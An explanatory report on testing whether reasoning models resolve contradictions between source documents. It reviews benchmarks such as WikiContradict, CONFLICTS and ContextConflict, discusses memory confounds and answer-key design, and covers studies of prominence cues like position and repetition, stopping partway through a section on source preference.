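# Can reasoning models resolve contradictions between source documents, and how can this be tested?

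## Conflicting documents and what internal reasoning means

People use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer questions from documents such as reports, web pages, contracts and case files. These documents sometimes contradict each other. For example, Wikipedia once included both the claim that three monks know the secret recipe for the French liqueur Chartreuse and the claim that only two do. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) found this contradiction through a tag that a Wikipedia editor had left on the article. They used it for one of the 253 questions in *WikiContradict*, a test in which each question comes with two contradictory passages.

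Suppose a model receives both passages and is asked how many monks know the recipe. Neither passage settles the matter, so the best reply gives both figures. Now suppose an invented third document records that one of the three monks has died and that nobody has taken his place. The right answer is then two. A model could reach it by connecting the death with the older figure, or by repeating whichever figure came last. A test that counted only right answers would score both methods the same.

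A document conflict is a set of two or more statements in the supplied documents that cannot all be true as they stand. Decisive evidence is the part of the documents that lets a reader work out the right answer. In the invented case, it is the record of the death. Resolving a conflict means reaching the answer that the decisive evidence supports, because of that evidence. Cue-following means giving the most prominent statement as the answer, whatever the decisive evidence says. A statement may be prominent because it comes late, is repeated or looks official. A model can also flag the conflict by telling the user about it, or abstain by declining to give a single answer.

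### How documents reach a model

The simplest way to give a model documents is to paste them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. In the other common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds the passages in a collection of texts that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave their models between 3 and 20 passages this way in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*. In both arrangements, the model receives one stretch of text. It gets no separate information about the sources, so a date or an author's name can affect the answer only if it appears in that text or if the model already associates it with the source.

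*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), traces contradictions between documents to misinformation and outdated information. Some contradictions are explicit, like the two figures for the monks, but others appear only after a calculation. One *WikiContradict* question is about how many people survived the sinking of the liner Lusitania. One of its two passages doesn't give this number, so the reader must subtract 1,195 from 1,959 to get 764, which the other passage contradicts. Such implicit contradictions make up 36% of that test. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built contradictions that take more steps to detect. In one example, two texts imply different release orders for two songs, and the reader must follow three linked facts to notice the conflict.

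### Conflicts with the model's memory

A model draws on both the documents it is given and the large amount of factual knowledge it learned in training. Researchers call this knowledge parametric knowledge, or memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights of the network. Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict. "Inter-context conflict" is a contradiction within the supplied material, the document conflict defined above. "Context-memory conflict", or memory conflict for short, arises when a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. "Intra-memory conflict" arises when inconsistent training data lead the model to give different answers to differently worded versions of one question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, which this report does not discuss further.

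The question in the title is about document conflict. Memory conflict matters here as a confounder, a second possible cause of the same result. If a model learned "three monks" in training and answers "three" after reading both passages, the answer may come from memory rather than from comparing the passages.

Research in this field began with conflicts between a document and what the model remembered from training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. For example, they changed a text on the First World War to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered "Germany". They mainly tested versions of T5, a text-generating network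 from 2020. A version trained on the question set Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often than smaller ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped passages were part of the cause. A text that makes London the capital of the United States and goes on to mention the Washington Monument does not hang together, and a model may discount it for that reason. They therefore asked each model a question without documents, recorded its answer along with a supporting passage in the model's own words, and had ChatGPT write a fresh, coherent passage in favour of a different answer. Their measure was the memorisation ratio,

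M = f_m / (f_m + f_c),

where f_m is how often the model gave its remembered answer and f_c how often it gave the answer that contradicted its memory. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, GPT-4 had a ratio of only 8.9% when it saw two passages against its memory and none in favour. With one passage on each side the ratio was 65.4%. With one passage for its memory and two against, it was still 50.3%.

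Those last two figures show why memory complicates a test of document conflict. An observer who did not know GPT-4's earlier answers might think it chose between two passages on their merits. Jin and colleagues found the same preference in other models of the period for documents that agreed with the model's memory, whether the memory was right or wrong. They also found that ChatGPT kept its remembered answer more often when that answer was wrong. When they gave it three passages that contradicted its memory on Natural Questions, the ratio was about 18% where the memory was correct and about 51% where it was incorrect. Memory can therefore raise or lower a score, and the best protection is to build conflicts from facts that no model could have learned.

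Hou and colleagues tested five models (Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo) on contradictions between real documents. They gave the models pairs of passages from Wikipedia, and two people graded each reply. A correct reply had to report both answers without preferring one. When simply told to answer from the passages, the models did this in 2% to 10% of cases. In most other cases they used only one passage, or gave both answers and then argued for one. A prompt that mentioned possible contradictions raised Llama 3 70B's score to 60% on explicit conflicts but only to about 18% on implicit ones. The graded sample had only 48 questions, and the comparison between explicit and implicit conflicts rests on even fewer. More fundamentally, the passages were equally credible and contained no decisive evidence, so the test measured whether models flagged contradictions.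 A model could do badly on it and still be able to resolve a conflict that had a solution.

These experiments all tested older models, such as T5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are generations behind the models on sale in December 2026. None of the models tested was trained as a reasoning model.

### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, calls these steps "internal reasoning tokens", where tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to the Claude models, describes a model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning those that fail. In its example, the model finds the greatest common divisor of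 1071 and 462, and the trace works through three divisions and reaches 21 before the reply to the user begins. For the Lusitania passages, a useful trace would contain the subtraction, its result of 764, and a comparison with the figure in the other passage.

In commercial products the user seldom sees this text. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. It returns at most a summary written by a different model, and for Claude Fable 5.2 only if the developer asks for it. A request for the model to set out its internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. Google likewise offers "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. A researcher who reads only a summary could miss a short remark that decided the model's answer, such as a note that one passage was newer. The reasoning of models with downloadable weights is easier to study, because whoever runs such a model can read every token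 it generates.

Thinking mode is a setting that makes a model write a trace before answering. Users can switch it off on some models, which makes it possible to compare the same model with and without a trace. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", and users can turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5 except at its two highest effort levels. They cannot turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2 or, according to Google Cloud, in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when thinking mode is on, a model may not write a trace for every question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the mode as "adaptive", meaning that the amount of thinking varies with the request, and the model may do none on an easy one.

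### Three senses of "internal reasoning"

When people say that a model resolves contradictions by "internal reasoning", they may mean steps it writes in its trace, computation that leaves no text, or work that the surrounding system does with outside help. Evidence for one of these processes is not evidence for the others.

People often use "internal reasoning" to mean the written steps in the trace. They are then claiming that the model wrote out a comparison of the documents and that this comparison led to its answer. Anyone with access to the trace can check the first part by reading it. The second part needs an experiment, because a model may write a sensible argument that had no influence on its answer.

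A different claim is that the model processes the conflict internally without writing any text about it. Between reading a prompt and producing a word, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, layer by layer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of conflict in these hidden states. They prepared inputs in two versions, one with a contradiction and one without, and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart using only the hidden states. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an AUC above 0.85 for most types of conflict. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random conflicting input above a random consistent one, so 0.5 is guessing. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern.

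So the hidden states carry information that separates contradictory documents from consistent ones. This doesn't show that the model uses that information to resolve the contradiction, and the same Llama model correctly answered only 24.8% of the questions on conflicting chains of inference, 27.5% of those with planted misinformation and 19.5% of those that depended on dates. A classifier can also detect any other regular difference between the two versions, such as a change of style where someone has inserted a sentence. An intervention provides better evidence that hidden states affect the outcome. During generation, Yang and colleagues shifted them towards the average of the states that each document produced on its own, and accuracy on the questions about dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. This shows that hidden states influence the answer, but not that the model weighs one document against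 another without the intervention.

Written steps and hidden computation overlap in practice, because hidden computation also produces every word of a trace. A model with thinking mode switched off may therefore still be reasoning in its hidden states, and a correct answer without a trace is not by itself evidence of cue-following.

The third sense is the loosest, because the reasoning is internal only to the system as a whole and the model has outside help. The system may search until it finds a third source, call a calculator, or pass the documents to a separate program that looks for contradictions (Xu and colleagues list several models specialised for this). *ReCon* (2026) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that assigns each retrieved document to its own agent (a model instance with a task of its own), lets the agents debate over several rounds, and combines their arguments into one answer.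 A high score in such cases describes the whole system's performance, which may well be what a company buying the system cares about, but the model might be unable to resolve the same conflict alone.

Internal reasoning has become harder to separate from outside input. Claude models can write reasoning between tool calls, so a single trace may mix the model's own steps with material it has just fetched. Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort levels in an agentic coding product, starting subagents (further model instances) to review its own work. The practical way to test what a model can do by itself is to send a single request to a single model, with all the documents in the prompt and no tools available.

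## Writing a conflict that has a known right response

A test item consists of documents, a question and an answer key. The item's writer must be able to show from the documents alone which response is right, which is harder than writing two statements that contradict each other.

Suppose the question is how many passengers an invented ferry company carried in 2025. The company's annual report gives 412,000. Two internal memos and a press summary at the end of the file give 421,000. The file also contains a table of the company's only three routes, with 148,000, 139,000 and 125,000 passengers. These add up to 412,000, so the annual report is right and 421,000 is wrong, even though it appears three times and comes last.

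The table determines which total is right, so the author can reverse the answer by changing only one number in the file. If the third route carried 134,000 passengers instead of 125,000, the sum is 421,000, and the memos and the press summary are right. If the author deletes the table, the file contains no reason to prefer either total, and the right reply gives both and says that the documents don't show which is correct. A reader might still trust an annual report more than a memo, but that is a guess based on which kind of document is usually right.

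The answer key depends on the table being complete and correct, as well as on the arithmetic. A charter service missing from the table could account for the 9,000 difference between the two totals, in which case 421,000 would be right. The sum would also be misleading if the table covered a different twelve months, or counted people twice when they changed boats. The author can rule out these problems with a note under the table: "All services, calendar year 2025, each passenger counted once." Stating in the question that the table is complete and correct is a stronger safeguard, but it makes the item easier by pointing the model to the decisive evidence.

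### What counts as a right response

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, built a dataset called CONFLICTS. They sorted 458 search queries into five categories, based on how the web pages Google returned for each query related to each other. For each category, they defined the reply a person would expect.

For 161 queries the pages agree, and a good reply gives the answer without hedging. For 115, the pages answer different versions of the question. For example, King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia is the largest airport by area and Atlanta's is the busiest by passengers, so a good reply gives both facts without presenting them as a dispute. For another 115, the pages give conflicting opinions or research findings, such as whether the hot dog's sausage came from Frankfurt or Vienna, and the reply should summarise the sides neutrally. For 62, some pages are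 out of date. For example, 258 people had visited the International Space Station by May 2022 and 279 by March 2024. The reply should give the newer figure and may mention the older one. For the last five, at least one page is wrong. One page dated the release of the fifth season of *Prison Break* to 30 May 2017, but the first episode had aired on 4 April. Another page gave 30 May as the date of the final episode, which may explain the mistake.

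Small changes to the ferry file produce items that call for each kind of response.

| What the ferry file contains | Right response |
|---|---|
| A complete route table that adds up to 412,000 | 412,000 |
| The same table with 134,000 for the third route | 421,000 |
| No table | Both figures, and a statement that the documents do not settle the matter |
| No table, but a later notice in which the auditor corrects 412,000 to 421,000 | 421,000; the reply may mention the older figure |
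| No table; the report covers January to December, the other papers April to March | Both figures, each with its period |
| No table; the report and the other papers concern two companies of the same name | Both figures, each with its company |
| Opposing views on whether the company should close a route | Both views, without a verdict |

A later date settles a conflict only if the fact could have changed in the meantime or the later document corrects the earlier one. A newer count of people who have visited the space station can replace an older one because the number keeps rising. A ferry company's total for a finished year doesn't keep rising, so a model that prefers the press summary to the annual report merely because the summary is newer is relying on a cue that doesn't settle the conflict.

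Conflicts of scope are easy to create by accident. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues found search snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A test author who shortens documents to extracts can remove the words that made them compatible, and the answer key will then record a contradiction that the originals do not contain.

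Cattan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, gave the expected kind of reply to 68.3% of the queries. It did better on content, including the right answer in 90.8% of its replies to questions that had one. It gave the expected kind of reply least often when opinions conflicted (36.2%), because it often presented only one side or favoured one. This figure rose to 87.9% when the prompt named the category of conflict, so the model could evidently write a neutral summary but mostly failed to recognise that the question needed one. When the researchers asked models to name the category, the best score was 65.3%. A test author therefore has to decide whether the prompt will describe the expected kind of reply, since scores with and without that description measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Flash also marked the replies, and agreed with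 human judgements in 89 of 100 checked examples.

### Contradictions that disappear with an explanation

Some statements only look contradictory. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" can both be true if Cassie buys the coffee for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, asked 13 models to write explanations of this kind for pairs of short sentences. Another model judged an explanation successful if it did not contradict the first sentence and, together with that sentence, made the second very likely. The scores cover the 195 pairs that the judge had at first called contradictory.

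Every model did better in thinking mode, but the gains varied widely. Qwen3.5-4B went from 13.3% to 40.5%, GPT-5.6 Luna from 35.4% to 62.1% and Qwen3.5-27B from 44.1% to 54.4%. Gemma 4 31B gained less than two points (45.6% to 47.2%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in both modes, gained less than one (62.1% to 62.6%). Thinking helped the models write explanations that led to the second sentence, but 8 of the 13 models also contradicted the first sentence slightly more often in thinking mode.

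In thinking mode, doubling the output length was associated with 44.3% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and the share of people who had called the pair contradictory. This share is only a rough measure of difficulty, so hard pairs may still have caused both the long reasoning and the failures. The success rates are also uncertain. On 79 explanations where two human raters agreed, the judge's verdict matched theirs 65 times, but the raters accepted only 57% of the explanations the judge had passed.

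An explanation that counts as successful in this study could be a wrong answer in a conflict test. For example, a model might remove a contradiction by replying that the ferry company carried 412,000 passengers on its routes and 9,000 on charters, even though no document mentions charters. The answer key should mark this reply wrong if the model presents the charters as fact, but may accept it if the model offers them as one possibility and says that the documents do not resolve the contradiction.

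The sentence pairs also show that people can disagree about whether two statements contradict each other. They came from a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair. Chan and colleagues used 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label, but none had all 100 votes for that label, and the average was 62. According to one sentence in a pair, a group cooked all its food in a single large clay pot, but according to the other, it used multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the group had replaced the pot several times as it wore out. Before including a contradiction in an answer key, an author should ask several other people whether they see it too, even if it seems obvious.

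### Ways of making a conflict

The simplest method is to swap one name for another, as Longpre and colleagues did. The test writer has exact control because both the original and the altered answer are known. This works well for testing whether a model follows a document or its memory. However, Xie and colleagues suspected that a model may notice the tampering without comparing any documents. Lee and colleagues add that conflicts made for a question have to stay close to its answer, which limits their variety. By their count, about three-quarters of the items in two earlier datasets contained just one contradiction, which a reader could find by comparing two facts.

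A language model can instead write a whole opposing text. For some of their items, Yang and colleagues took sentences from research abstracts and had GPT-5 write the same number reporting the opposite finding. The new sentences had to match the originals in style and give a plausible reason for the difference, such as another method or outcome. These items test whether a model is misled by a convincing falsehood. But the better the imitation, the less evidence the documents contain about which side is false. Unless the test's author adds decisive evidence, such as a retraction notice, the right response is to say that the documents do not settle the question.

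Lee and colleagues built the MAGIC dataset from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object. One triplet records that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. They contradicted it indirectly with two others, which state that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. The reader has to infer that a municipality cannot lie in two neighbouring states. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed the altered triplets, two researchers removed trivial or incoherent ones, and GPT-4o-mini turned the original and altered graphs into prose. The dataset contains 1,080 pairs of texts, and in 588 of them finding the contradiction takes more than one step.

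This method lets the test writer control the number of steps and record exactly where the conflict lies. MAGIC tests only detection, though, because nothing in a pair shows which text is right. GPT-4o-mini reported a conflict in 83.6% of pairs and located all its parts in 55.0%. The only reasoning model of the five tested, o1, scored 68.1% and 49.7%. Since every pair contains a conflict, a model that always reported one would get full marks for detection, which puts a cautious model at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues note that o1 tended to answer "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. In their example, A consists of B in one text, while in the other A has C and B is not part of C. Both texts can be true, just as a car has an engine and a boot, and the engine is not part of the boot. The answer key is therefore arguably wrong on items like this, and o1's answer correct.

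An author can also start from a logic problem with a known conclusion and add premises that support a different one. This tests inference directly and needs little background knowledge, but an added premise can change the right answer without the author noticing. Yang and colleagues used this method on two sets of logic problems and had two people independently label every resulting item. For one set, they prompted GPT-5 to leave the premises unchanged half the time. Items without an added conflict are useful for comparison but should be scored separately.

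The most expensive method is to have an expert write both the contradictory passage and the evidence that settles it. It suits contracts and medical notes, where a false detail must look plausible to another specialist. Weak evidence suggests that people write subtler material than models do. To test their judge, Chan and colleagues produced explanations that sounded relevant but explained nothing. The judge wrongly accepted about 2% of those written by GPT-5.6 Terra and 6% of those written by hand, but the 6% was only 3 out of 50. Experts tend to settle a conflict with professional knowledge that is not in the documents, without realising it. Someone from outside the field can catch this by trying to answer from the documents alone.

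### Controls for memory and for the answer key

Models can rely on their memory even when a document contradicts it correctly. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, measured this with TRACK, a set of 1,500 problems divided equally among linked questions about Wikidata facts, programming problems and mathematics problems. An example of a linked question is "Where was the spouse of the current British prime minister born?" The researchers broke each problem into the facts it required and asked the model for each fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer was not the most frequent one. They then gave the model the whole problem twice, once on its own and once with the unknown facts supplied.

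On the Wikidata questions, the supplied facts raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of right answers from 17.1% to 90.9%, but Llama 3.2 11B's only from 32.6% to 34.0%. Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini check whether the model's reasoning contained all the facts that the problem required. Llama 3.2 11B gave a right answer with complete facts in only 13.1% of cases, so most of its right answers came from reasoning that lacked at least one required fact or got it wrong. A model can be right by coincidence if, for example, it mistakes a former president for the current one when asked where the president's spouse was born, and both presidents' spouses come from the same town. In a well-made item, reasoning from the wrong fact leads to a different answer, as it does with 412,000 and 421,000.

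Longer thinking did not reliably help the models use the supplied facts. With it, Qwen3-1.7B's share of right answers on the Wikidata questions fell from 90.9% to 51.2%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 91.6% to 93.7%. Irrelevant material lowered performance more. When the prompt contained the unknown facts for 500 questions at once, the share of problems on which Qwen3-8B met both conditions fell from 77.7% to 51.5% without longer thinking, and from 73.6% to 11.2% with it. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. Feng and colleagues also report that supplying correct facts can make answers worse, but when the facts were added to the prompt without longer thinking, these declines were small enough to be due to chance.

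Fictional entities, such as the ferry company, remove most of this interference, but they don't remove general beliefs, such as the belief that annual reports are more reliable than memos. Memory can matter even when the only task is to notice a contradiction. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B detected slightly more conflicts about facts already in their memory.

Asking the question without the documents tests whether a model can give the invented answer without having read it. If the model answers 412,000 passengers, the item has leaked into its training data or the question reveals the answer. This test works best with open questions, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

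Next, the author should test the model with the decisive document alone. For the ferry item, the prompt would include only the route table and ask for the total. A model that cannot add the three numbers will also fail the full item, but not because of the conflict. If the model adds them correctly here but answers 421,000 when the prompt also includes the memos, the memos probably caused the error. The author should repeat both runs several times, because models can give different answers to the same prompt.

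People must also check the answer key. At least two should answer from the documents without seeing it, and they should be allowed to answer "the documents do not settle this". For CONFLICTS, two annotators labelled each query independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. Feng and colleagues relied mainly on two language models, which rated 94.3% of the required facts as correct and 88.0% as necessary. By that estimate, about one required fact in eight was unnecessary, so a model could skip it and still reason correctly. In the ferry item, the author can test whether the table is necessary by removing it. If someone can still name the right total, they have found a clue that the author overlooked.

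### ContextConflict

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published ContextConflict, the largest recent test of conflicts between supplied texts. The dataset has 5,781 items of six types. GPT-5 helped write material in about 30% of the items, and the rest keep the wording of older datasets. The researchers call a conflict explicit if detecting it takes at most one step of inference, and implicit if it takes at least two. They classify about 35% of the items as implicit.

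| Type | Items | Implicit | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | 787 | 25.4% | Derive the one conclusion that the texts support |
| Misinformation | 1,004 | 37.1% | Give the true answer despite false texts |
| Temporal | 960 | 93.5% | Give the answer that held at the time in question |
| Granularity | 1,020 | 7.4% | Combine compatible statements of different detail |
| Perspective | 1,010 | 49.5% | Present opposing views evenly |
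| Ambiguity | 1,000 | 0.0% | Tell apart people or things that share a name |

Inferential, misinformation and temporal items have a single right answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the key. For granularity, perspective and ambiguity items, the model writes a summary, and the researchers measure how evenly it draws on the texts. They call this measure Balance, although a lower value means the summary is more balanced.

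To compute it, they first estimate how much each text contributed to the reply. A small separate model, Llama-3.2-1B, calculates how probable the reply's wording is when the prompt contains only some of the texts. The contribution of text i is the average rise in log-probability per token when text i joins a set of the others. The average covers every possible set and gives equal weight to each size of set. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The researchers set negative contributions to zero and convert the rest into shares that add up to 1. With n texts and the shares p_1 to p_n in ascending order,

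Balance = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (2i − n − 1) p_i,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. With two texts, Balance is the difference between their shares. If one accounts for 70% of a reply and the other for 30%, it is 0.40, or 40 on the percentage scale that the researchers use. Equal shares give 0, and a reply that draws on one text only gives 100.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models. All of them are older than the current models from the same companies.

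| Model | Inferential (accuracy, %) | Misinformation (accuracy, %) | Temporal (accuracy, %) | Ambiguity (Balance) | Granularity (Balance) | Perspective (Balance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
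| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

The Balance scores support only broad comparisons. On 108 replies, the measure agreed with each of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but that agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers repeated the calculation with other models in place of Llama-3.2-1B and concluded that the ranking hardly changed. On perspective items, however, GPT-OSS-20B moves from sixth of seven in the table above to first when Gemma-2B does the calculation. Balance also doesn't measure whether a reply takes sides, so a summary that describes two views at equal length and then endorses one could still score well.

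### Label noise and task format

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more than half of the inferential items. Yang and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning under conflict is a bottleneck even for the strongest models, but their figures make it doubtful that this fully explains the failures. Models were most accurate on temporal items, almost all of which are implicit, and least accurate on inferential items, three-quarters of which are explicit. The published sample items suggest what else makes the inferential items difficult.

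One inferential item asks whether it is true, false or uncertain that the Czech choral conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. The texts include statements that all choral conductors are musicians, that some musicians love music, that people who write instructional books on music are often enthusiasts, and that scholars may study liturgical chant for historical reasons. The expected answer is "uncertain", but the question allows this answer only if different pieces of evidence lead to conflicting results. Here they do not, because none of them shows whether Venhoda loved music, so even a model that reasons well has no correct option to choose. Other inferential items come from medical cases in which two lines of reasoning reach different diagnoses. A low score on those items may reflect a lack of medical knowledge.

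The published misinformation item has a more basic fault, because nothing in its three texts shows which are false. The question is whether activating an enzyme called AMPK, for example with the drug metformin, reduces established lung fibrosis in mice, and the answer must be yes or no. One text reports that metformin speeds up recovery. The other two, which the dataset marks as false, report the opposite in equally technical language. A reader without outside knowledge could only say that the evidence conflicts, but the format doesn't allow that answer. A model can match the key only by recalling the real research or by happening to follow the right text. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest accuracy on misinformation, 38.6%, although its answers stayed closest to the supplied texts. The researchers checked 30% of the misinformation items built from research abstracts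 for consistency of style and argument, but they do not report checking whether the texts are enough to answer the question.

The temporal sample is much closer to the ferry example. The question is which university a researcher called Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One text places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The other, dated December 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University, so he had been there since 2024 and was there in 2030. "Attended" suits a student better than a member of staff, but the answer follows from the texts. Two people checked every item from this source, but two people also labelled each of the altered logic problems, so careful checking alone does not explain the higher scores.

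Faulty items cannot account for all the errors, because the models saw the same items and their accuracy on temporal conflicts ranged from 19.5% to 68.0%. When Yang and colleagues shifted the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B at the first word of its reply, its accuracy on inferential items rose from 35.7% to 46.8%, so it had earlier failed at least some items that it could answer. The study gives no human accuracy, so the share of errors caused by faulty items is unknown. To estimate it, people would have to answer a sample of the items from the texts alone, with "not settled" allowed as an answer. The models' accuracy on the items where those people agreed with the key would be a better measure of how well the models resolve conflicts.

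## Separating reasoning from copying the most prominent passage

Even with a faultless answer key, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. In the original ferry file, a model can get 412,000 by adding the figures for the three routes or by copying the annual report. To tell which it did, the author needs versions of the file in which the two methods give different answers.

### Which cues can be evidence

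A prominence cue is a feature that makes a statement stand out without making it true. An author can vary each of the following cues without changing the route table.

| Cue | How to vary it in the ferry file | Can it be evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the file | Move the press summary to the beginning, middle or end | No |
| Coming last among the conflicting statements | Swap the places of the press summary and the annual report | No |
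| Repetition | Paste in the press summary twice | No |
| Number of agreeing sources | Add a port authority's figure of 421,000 | Yes, if the port authority did its own count |
| Stated authority | Swap the titles "annual report" and "press summary" | Sometimes |
| Date | Swap the dates on the two documents | Yes, if the fact can change or the later document corrects the earlier one |
| Length | Add paragraphs about the weather to one document | No |
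| Style | Rewrite one document as a chatty email | Weakly, as a hint about who wrote it and how carefully |
| Word overlap with the question | Use the question's exact words in one document | No, it only shows that the passage is on topic |
| Language | Translate one document | No |

The order of documents is never evidence in itself, but in an undated log or email thread, readers can tell from it which message is newer. A test author who wants to measure the effect of order alone should therefore date every document.

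Repetition can look like agreement on the page, but only agreement between independent sources is additional evidence. Suppose two sources give a total of 421,000 and a third gives 412,000. If one of these totals must be true, and each source is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, the odds in favour of 421,000 are (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4 to 1. If one of the two agreeing sources copied the other, the odds are even, and a reader who goes with the majority is counting the same evidence twice.

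Authority and dates need the same care. Preferring an audited report to a memo may be sensible, so a test that marks it as a mistake could penalise good reasoning. The test's author can avoid this by including evidence that outweighs a source's authority or date, such as the complete route table.

### Conflicts that nothing in the documents settles

Most research on these cues has used conflicts without decisive evidence. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, the capital of an invented country, Xaltruvia, was Dralveth in one statement, Fyrundell in another and Zequarith in the third. They created 1,764 documents by varying the order of the statements, their place in the text, how often each appeared (once, twice or five times) and whether the surrounding article was on a related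 topic. They then calculated which of the three names each of eight open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, assigned the highest probability.

The results are odds ratios, where 2 means that a feature doubles the odds of the model choosing a statement. When the statements stood together at the start of an unrelated article, giving the first statement five times instead of once multiplied its odds by 63 in Llama 3.1 8B, 26 in Gemma 2 9B, 8 in Qwen2.5 32B and only 2.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. Repetition raised a statement's odds in every model, but the effect did not shrink steadily with model size.

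The effect of position had no such common direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, coming third rather than first multiplied a statement's odds of being chosen by 0.12 when all three statements were together at the start of the document. When they were spread out near the end, the combined factor was about 14 in favour of the third. Someone who tested only one layout could have concluded that the model favours early statements, or that it favours late ones. Even the invented names affected its choices. On the geography question, the model's odds of choosing Zequarith were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth.

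When the eight open-weight models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano wrote replies instead, an average of 83% of the replies gave a single name. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) uses its title phrase for such replies, which rely on one part of the documents and hide the part that contradicts it. But in a pilot with 50 documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two largest OpenAI models tried, consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose. The researchers then left them out of the main experiment, so its results describe only the models that were worse at noticing contradictions.

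A follow-up study with newer models, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), seems at first to contradict that pilot, but its prompt discouraged models from mentioning conflicts. The study inserted two conflicting names into collections of news articles in two languages and told models to answer with only the full name. GPT-5.2, set to its lowest thinking effort, gave both names in none of 2,400 queries on collections of about 1,000 words and in 13 of 2,400 on collections of about 25,000 words. In a smaller set of runs without the instruction to give only the name, models mentioned more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority.

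The study's method for isolating a cue is more useful here than its totals. Each collection had a second version in which the two names kept their places but swapped languages. A model that picked the name in the Chinese article both times was probably choosing by language, while one that picked the same name both times was choosing by something else, such as the name itself or its place in the collection. Most models favored the other statement over the Russian one more often than chance would explain, although they could find Russian statements when nothing contradicted them. A single version could not have shown this, because a model might have preferred one of the names.

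### Repetition against credibility

Repetition can also override a cue that may be real evidence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other things. The tables in a pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and their plain format kept style and length almost equal. The model had to choose between the two values without writing any reasoning. The researchers measured the effect of naming sources as

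source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the value in table A. They showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the table in a particular position would show no preference for a source.

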